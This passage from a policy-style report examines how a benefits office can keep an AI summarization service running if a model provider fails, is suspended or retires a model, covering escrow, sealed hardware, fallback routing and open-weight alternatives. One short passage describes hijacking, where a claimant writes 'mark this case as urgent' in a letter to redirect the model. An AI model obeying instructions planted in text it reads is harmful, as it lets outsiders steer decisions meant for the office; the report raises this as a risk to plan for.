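Codekeeper charges from $599 a month for one application, plus $499 to set up the agreement and $199 an hour to process a release. Plans starting at $1,019 include up to four test rebuilds a year. With plans starting at $1,799, the company keeps a failed vendor's servers, model connections and databases paid for and running for an agreed period.

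This could be valuable to the benefits office if its software supplier failed. The page gives the example of Builder.ai, which was worth $1.5 billion before it entered insolvency in May 2025 and left customers to work out how to keep their apps running. If the office's supplier failed like this, the model's provider would still be selling it, and someone with the prompts and settings could reconnect it. The basic plan would cost $7,687 in its first year. But if the provider retired the model, Codekeeper's approach would be to redeploy on another one, and the office would have to repeat its 16 weeks of tests.

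### Escrow of a fine-tuned version

Small companies that sell fine-tuned models are the providers least likely to refuse to part with their weights. State of AI's briefing recommends that they deposit the fine-tuned weights and the training data every quarter and give the customer a permanent license. That works if the seller started from an open-weight model, since the customer could then run the fine-tuned model on any suitable host.

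If the seller fine-tuned a closed model through a provider's service, the deposit would be of little use without the provider's original weights. The customer would have to train another model on the saved examples. According to the briefing, this can take weeks to months and may not reproduce the original performance.

### A cloud host that carries on

Ku and Siddiqui point out that Google Cloud set later shutdown dates for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 than Anthropic did, much as Amazon did for Claude 3 Haiku. A continuity clause could build on this practice by having the provider license the host in advance to keep serving a model for, say, a year after the provider retires it or becomes insolvent. The host would pass on a share of the revenue.

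This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties. The host already has the serving system, chips and engineers, so nobody has to create a new copy or train the customer's staff. Customers that already use the host wouldn't have to move. The insolvency rules also fit better, because the host has a license to run the model and could argue that section 365(n) lets it keep that license as long as it pays royalties.

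The provider would still have to agree, and it might fear strengthening a competitor, since some hosts sell their own models. The host could also change its filters or drop the model if few people used it. A government that orders a provider to stop serving a model can give the host the same order.

### Sealed hardware

Sealed hardware would let a model run at a site that its owner can't copy it from. The process has four steps.

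1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the site.
2. The chips there measure the software they are about to run and sign a report of the result.
3. A key server checks the report and sends the decryption key only if the software is the approved version.
4. The weights exist in readable form only inside the protected part of the chips, and the customer receives nothing but answers.

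Big companies already use the basic technique. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) cites Google's Private AI Compute, which runs models such as Gemini inside protected areas of Google's own chips. This is easier than escrow because Google owns both the model and the building. At a customer's site, many people would have physical access to the machine, which would give them more ways to attack it than a remote hacker has.

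The same paper discusses another kind of lock, in which a developer builds a key into the weights so that the model performs badly without it. Its main criticism is that many such locks are designed for a model that never changes, while companies update their models every few weeks or months. This would matter less for an escrowed snapshot, which isn't supposed to change.

A provider that runs the key server for the escrowed weights can still cut the customer off, and the model may stop working if the provider goes bankrupt. If an escrow agent holds the key instead, the customer is safer but the provider has less control. A useful contract would give the key to the agent and let the provider block its use only through a court.

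Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends something close to escrow for countries other than the United States and China. To soften the effect of a cutoff, they would run applications that matter for national security in high-security data centers at home, under contracts with foreign developers. Leicht accepts that no country can remove the risk entirely. An American developer would need permission to send its weights abroad, and Washington would probably want a way to switch the models off.

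### A public custodian

A national archive or a public computing center could hold deposits for every customer in the country. It could afford better security than most private agents, and it wouldn't go bankrupt or sell to a competitor. But holding the weights of every leading model would make it a target for the most capable attackers, and public custody would not reassure a provider in a dispute with the same government. A custodian in Washington also wouldn't help a British office much.

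A custodian makes more sense for answering claimants' questions about old decisions, which may require the original model, than for keeping services running. Ku and Siddiqui explain that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep specified documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but that neither duty requires them to keep the model available. A custodian could run old models only when a court or an auditor asked, so a few servers might be enough for a whole country.

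In *AI Model History Is Being Lost*, Vale worries that researchers are losing old models. A commenter on the essay suggested that a charitable foundation could keep them, but doubted that any leading laboratory would release its old models under a free license.

### Release of retired models only

A retired model earns its provider nothing, so releasing it should cost the provider less than releasing a model still in use. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* cites maintenance work and limited capacity as the reasons past models don't stay available. If those are the only obstacles, someone else could run the weights that Anthropic has promised to preserve.

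Providers probably have other reasons to object to escrow. An old model can still reveal how its maker builds models, and a thief or a careless customer could remove its safety filters. These objections weaken with time. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the old one adds little danger, although its exact behavior may still be valuable to a customer that has built checks around it.

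An experiment by Siddiqui, which had models approve or decline 50 cases, shows the value of those habits. Ku later compared two of the models because Groq, a host, recommended one as the replacement for the other. The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Ku chose the pairing after the results were in, and the two models had run with different settings, so the settings may account for as much of the difference as the models do. The result is still a reason to distrust a host's claim that a successor will do the same job. Both models were open-weight, so a customer that disliked the change could have kept the old one, which customers of closed models can't do.

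The release would help the benefits office only if it came before the shutdown date and a host was ready to run the model. If the office waited until the last day, it would have a gap in service while the host set the model up.

### How the variants cope with each failure

In the table, "works" assumes that the provider has signed the contract and that someone has tested the arrangement.

| Variant | Outage | Government order | Insolvency | Retirement | Silent update |
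|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy handed to the customer | Too slow unless the copy is already running | Doubtful, since the order may cover the copy | Works with a license, chips and staff | Works if listed as a release event | Gives the customer a fixed version to compare with or move to |
| Fine-tuned version of an open-weight model | Works if a second host is ready | Probably works | Works if the seller fails | Works | Works if the customer runs the deposited version |
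| Cloud host that carries on | Works if only the provider's own servers fail | Fails if the order covers the host | Probably works | Works for the agreed period | Helps little, since the host can change its settings |
| Sealed hardware | Works if already running | Fails if the key holder has to obey | Works if the provider doesn't hold the key | Works if the provider doesn't hold the key | Works while the approved software stays fixed |
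| Public custodian | Too slow | Depends on whose government it is | Works if the custodian has enough servers | Works, mainly for checking old decisions | Gives auditors a fixed version to compare with |
| Release of retired models only | No help | No help for a model still in service | No help for a model still in service | Works if release comes before shutdown | No help |

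## Second suppliers and open-weight fallbacks

A customer that can't get a copy of its provider's weights, even in escrow, can still keep another model ready. A second source is another supplier that can deliver an equivalent product. For the benefits office, that means a different provider whose model has passed the same tests on the same kinds of letters. A fallback is whatever does the work when the main model fails, which could be a second source, an older model from the same provider, or clerks reading the letters.

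A contract with another supplier provides a fallback only once that supplier's model has been tested. If the office had signed with a rival provider but never run a letter through its model, it would still need 16 weeks of tests when its main model stopped. The contract would save only procurement time, though for a public office that can be months.

### Why a seller might welcome a rival

Chip buyers have wanted second sources for decades. Computer makers often prefer chips made by more than one company because this helps ensure competition and a reliable supply, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994). The developer therefore licenses another company to make and sell the chip in return for a royalty. IBM would use Intel's x86 chips only if Intel provided a second source, according to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge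 J. Barton Phelps*. In February 1982, Intel signed a ten-year agreement with its competitor AMD.

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show that a monopolist can raise its profits by licensing a competitor. Customers who have to spend money setting up a new product know that the seller can raise the price afterward. If the setup cost is large, the seller gains by committing in advance to later competition.

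Suppose a service is worth $500,000 a year to a customer for two years, costs the seller $100,000 a year to supply, and costs the customer $600,000 to set up. A seller with no rivals will charge the full $500,000 in the second year. A customer who foresees this would refuse even a free first year, because that year's service is worth $100,000 less than the setup costs.

Suppose the seller licenses a rival for a royalty of $100,000 in the second year. Competition lowers that year's price to $200,000, which covers the rival's costs and the royalty. The customer then gains $300,000 in the second year, so it will pay up to $200,000 for the first. The seller earns $100,000 in each year, whichever company supplies the second. If the setup had cost only $300,000, the seller could have won the customer without a rival by charging $200,000 in the first year and $500,000 in the second. Farrell and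 Gallini likewise find that the commitment typically adds nothing when setup costs are small.

A supplier's commitment to a second source has to be binding. The arbitrator in the AMD case found that Intel decided in 1984 to be the only maker of its next big chip, the 386, and hid this from AMD and the public because it feared losing sales. An Intel manager wrote in 1985 that the company didn't need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". AMD had to copy the design by taking the chip apart. Its version went into production in March 1991, nearly five years after Intel's became available, and until then computer makers that had counted on AMD had no second source in practice.

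An AI provider can make a weak version of this commitment by licensing its model to several hosts. Publishing the weights is a much stronger commitment, because any host may then offer the model and the developer can't withdraw it.

### Routing, prompts and drills

The benefits office reaches its model through a software supplier, so the supplier would have to build most of the technical arrangement. *Do Not Single-Source Your AI* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied, starts with a gateway, or routing layer, between the supplier's software and several models. LiteLLM is a free gateway that the supplier could run itself. OpenRouter does the same job as an online service, which adds another company that can fail.

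The routing layer holds an ordered list of models and moves to the next one when a request fails. LiteLLM has separate fallbacks for ordinary errors, refusals on safety grounds, and texts too long for the first model. The safety fallback matters for letters that mention self-harm, which a filter might block. None of these fallbacks would catch a summary that arrived on time but left out the deadline, so the office would still need clerks to check samples of the summaries.

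Switching at the first error would often be a mistake. Half of the recent Claude incidents lasted less than 80 minutes, and most letters can wait that long for the model the office knows best. A sensible rule might be to retry for two hours before switching and send urgent letters to clerks in the meantime.

The supplier should keep a separate prompt for each model. Tursio's prompts, for example, worked perfectly on one OpenAI model and slightly less well on its successors. The test letters and lists of required facts should be the same for every model, because otherwise the office couldn't tell whether a lower score meant a worse fallback or a harder test.

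The easiest way to keep a fallback model working is to use it regularly. The supplier could send it 500 of the day's 10,000 letters, so that an expired password or a changed filter would show up within hours. Clerks would also get used to its style and typical mistakes.

Sending the fallback a small share of the letters each day doesn't show whether it can handle all of them. If it had to summarize 7,000 letters in eight hours, it would receive about 15 letters, or roughly 34,000 tokens, a minute. A supplier's limit for a little-used account could be lower than that. The office could therefore turn off its main model for a whole working day four times a year and record how long the switch took, how many letters were finished and how many facts were missing from the summaries. If the drill went badly, the office could switch back to the main model that afternoon.

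### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models were once too weak to replace closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four tests into one score, on which the open-weight Llama-2-70B got 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. In December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight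 model.

Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Its score on this index matched that of Claude Fable 5, which the US government suspended in June, but nobody can withdraw Ergo because its weights are public.

Other estimates are mostly longer, especially for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag there at six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version of that model and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that each kind of model can complete. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 sets of tests, eight of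 them private.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
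| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Public test scores may overstate a model's ability because developers can tune it to questions that anyone can read. The benefits office's letters are a private test, so the office should expect the larger gap found on such tests.

Even a ten-month gap probably wouldn't matter much for this work. The fallback has to match the model that the office approved, which may itself be a year old, and summarizing a letter is far from the hardest thing these models do. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do tasks of less than eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, which includes work like the office's summaries. A hospital that wanted help with rare diagnoses would have more reason to worry about the gap.

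### What a downloaded copy protects against

AISI describes open weights as a base that providers "can't change or deprecate". If the office keeps its own copy, the developer can't recall it either. The office could test the fallback thoroughly once and keep it while its main model went through three or four replacements. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Michael Pelosi of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who describes this kind of control as being the only one with access to "the off switch". Cohere sells itself on that promise, but he is right that only whoever holds a downloaded copy can turn it off.

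The office could get most of this protection without its own servers by paying a host to run the model and keeping a spare copy of the weights on a disk.

| Event | Model runs at an outside host | Model runs on the office's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retires or recalls the model | Host can continue, or the office can move its copy | Keeps running |
| Silent change | Host can change precision, filters or software | Only the office can change it |
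| Outage | Another host may offer the same model | The office's engineers have to fix it |
| Government order | Host may have to stop | The order would have to bind the office |
| Cost while idle | Almost nothing | About $210,000 a year for an eight-chip server |

For most offices, using a host is better than running the model on their own server. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights, too many for an ordinary office server. Its output cost $4.40 per million tokens in June, according to Digital Applied. At that price, the office's summaries would cost about $277 a month, compared with $2,520 for Claude Fable 5.2. Processing the letters themselves would cost extra with either model.

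Smaller models may eventually make it practical for the office to run a fallback on its own hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. An office that needed only last year's quality could then keep a fallback on a single machine, which would still work if the internet connection failed.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model takes over work that a provider normally does. Nobody is obliged to repair an old open-weight model, and the software that runs it needs security updates. The developer also can't monitor misuse or block an abusive user. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. However, GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust than other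 Chinese open-weight models against hijacking, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions. A claimant could try this by writing "mark this case as urgent" in a letter. The damage would be small as long as the model only writes summaries and a clerk makes the decisions.

Licenses differ too. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT license, while the license for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code allows commercial use but requires attribution. A developer can choose stricter terms for its next model, so the office should save the license along with the weights. Open weights alone don't make a model open source. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An office that has to tell an auditor what data its model was trained on would be no better off with one of these than with a closed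 model.

A license from the developer doesn't override the law where the office is. An office that runs a Chinese model on a British server sends no letters to China, but its government can still forbid it to use the model or set conditions on buying it. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it. An American office could avoid much of that risk by choosing Ergo, though Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. The office should ask its lawyers before it starts testing, since a ban would waste the 16 weeks.

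### When both suppliers fail together

A second supplier gives much less protection if the same event can stop both. Suppose each model is unavailable for ten of the 2,000 hours an office works in a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down at once for about three minutes a year. If one of those ten hours has a shared cause, both will be down at once for about an hour, or 20 times as long.

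A shared cloud is the most obvious reason a main model and its fallback might fail together. Amazon's cloud offers both Claude and OpenAI's models, so an office could buy both through one account. A network fault at Amazon, or a dispute over the account, could then cut off both. The routing layer should also run somewhere else, or it will fail along with the models.

Suppliers in the same country are subject to the same government, so a single order could cut off more than one of them. A second host for Fable 5 would not have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that US rules could cut off their projects. An office in Lisbon with one model from Anthropic and one from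 OpenAI would be protected against either company's mistakes, but not against a US order covering both.

Digital Applied goes further and argues that a fallback from the same vendor fails completely in an export-control shutdown. That wasn't true in June, because an office that had already tested Claude Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that evening. The advice against relying on one vendor is sound for other cases, such as insolvency, a closed account or a ban on the whole company like the one the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic.

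A rush of customers to the same substitute is harder to plan for, because each customer's choice looks sensible by itself. Cohere reported a surge of inquiries from businesses after the June shutdown. If thousands of organizations have the same popular model second on their lists, the service may slow down or its provider may turn customers away on the day they all need it. Windsurf had this problem in 2025 even though it was the only customer Anthropic had cut off. The office could pay for reserved capacity, or choose an open-weight model that several hosts offer and open accounts with two of them.

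### What happened in June 2026

Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of a failover during the Fable 5 suspension. Digital Applied writes that the teams with the least disruption already had a routing layer, but it names none of them and sells help with building routing layers. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders wanted the suspension order reversed, arguing that it deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2 took its place. GLM-5.2's weights came out on June 16, four days after the order, so anyone who moved a critical service to it that week had little time to test it.

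The lack of stories is unsurprising because the model was only three days old, but it means the case for fallbacks rests mainly on reasoning and older episodes. The Pentagon now wants several models for its classified work because of a model removal that took months.

### Twelve working days with a fallback

Suppose the benefits office has an approved fallback model that passed its tests on typed, routine letters, which make up 7,000 of the day's 10,000. When the main model stops, the fallback summarizes those 7,000 and the clerks read 2,000 of the others in full. That leaves 1,000 letters unread each day, compared with 8,000 without a fallback. Over the 12 working days of a suspension like Fable 5's, the backlog would be 12,000 letters instead of 96,000.

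The result depends on how ready the fallback is on the first day. The middle row of the table assumes the supplier needs five working days to connect a model that has already passed its tests.

| State of the second model when the first one stops | Letters unread after 12 working days |
|---|---|
| Contract only | 96,000 |
| Tested but not connected | 47,000 |
| Already summarizing some letters every day | 12,000 |

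The figure of 12,000 also depends on the office finding extra staff. If 10,000 summaries normally fill the clerks' day, 7,000 take up 70% of it, leaving time to read only 600 letters in full. The backlog would then grow by 2,400 letters a day and reach 28,800. That is still less than a third of the backlog without a fallback, but the plan should include overtime or temporary workers.

A fallback also helps with announced retirements. If the provider gave 60 days' notice and the office had the extra staff, the backlog at the end of the office's tests would be 37,000 letters instead of 296,000.

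The handwritten and complicated letters would wait, and they may include some of the most urgent. The office could still run the fallback on them to decide which the clerks should read first. The fallback hasn't passed its tests on these letters, but an error in the reading order would do less harm than an error in a summary, because a clerk would eventually read every letter in full.
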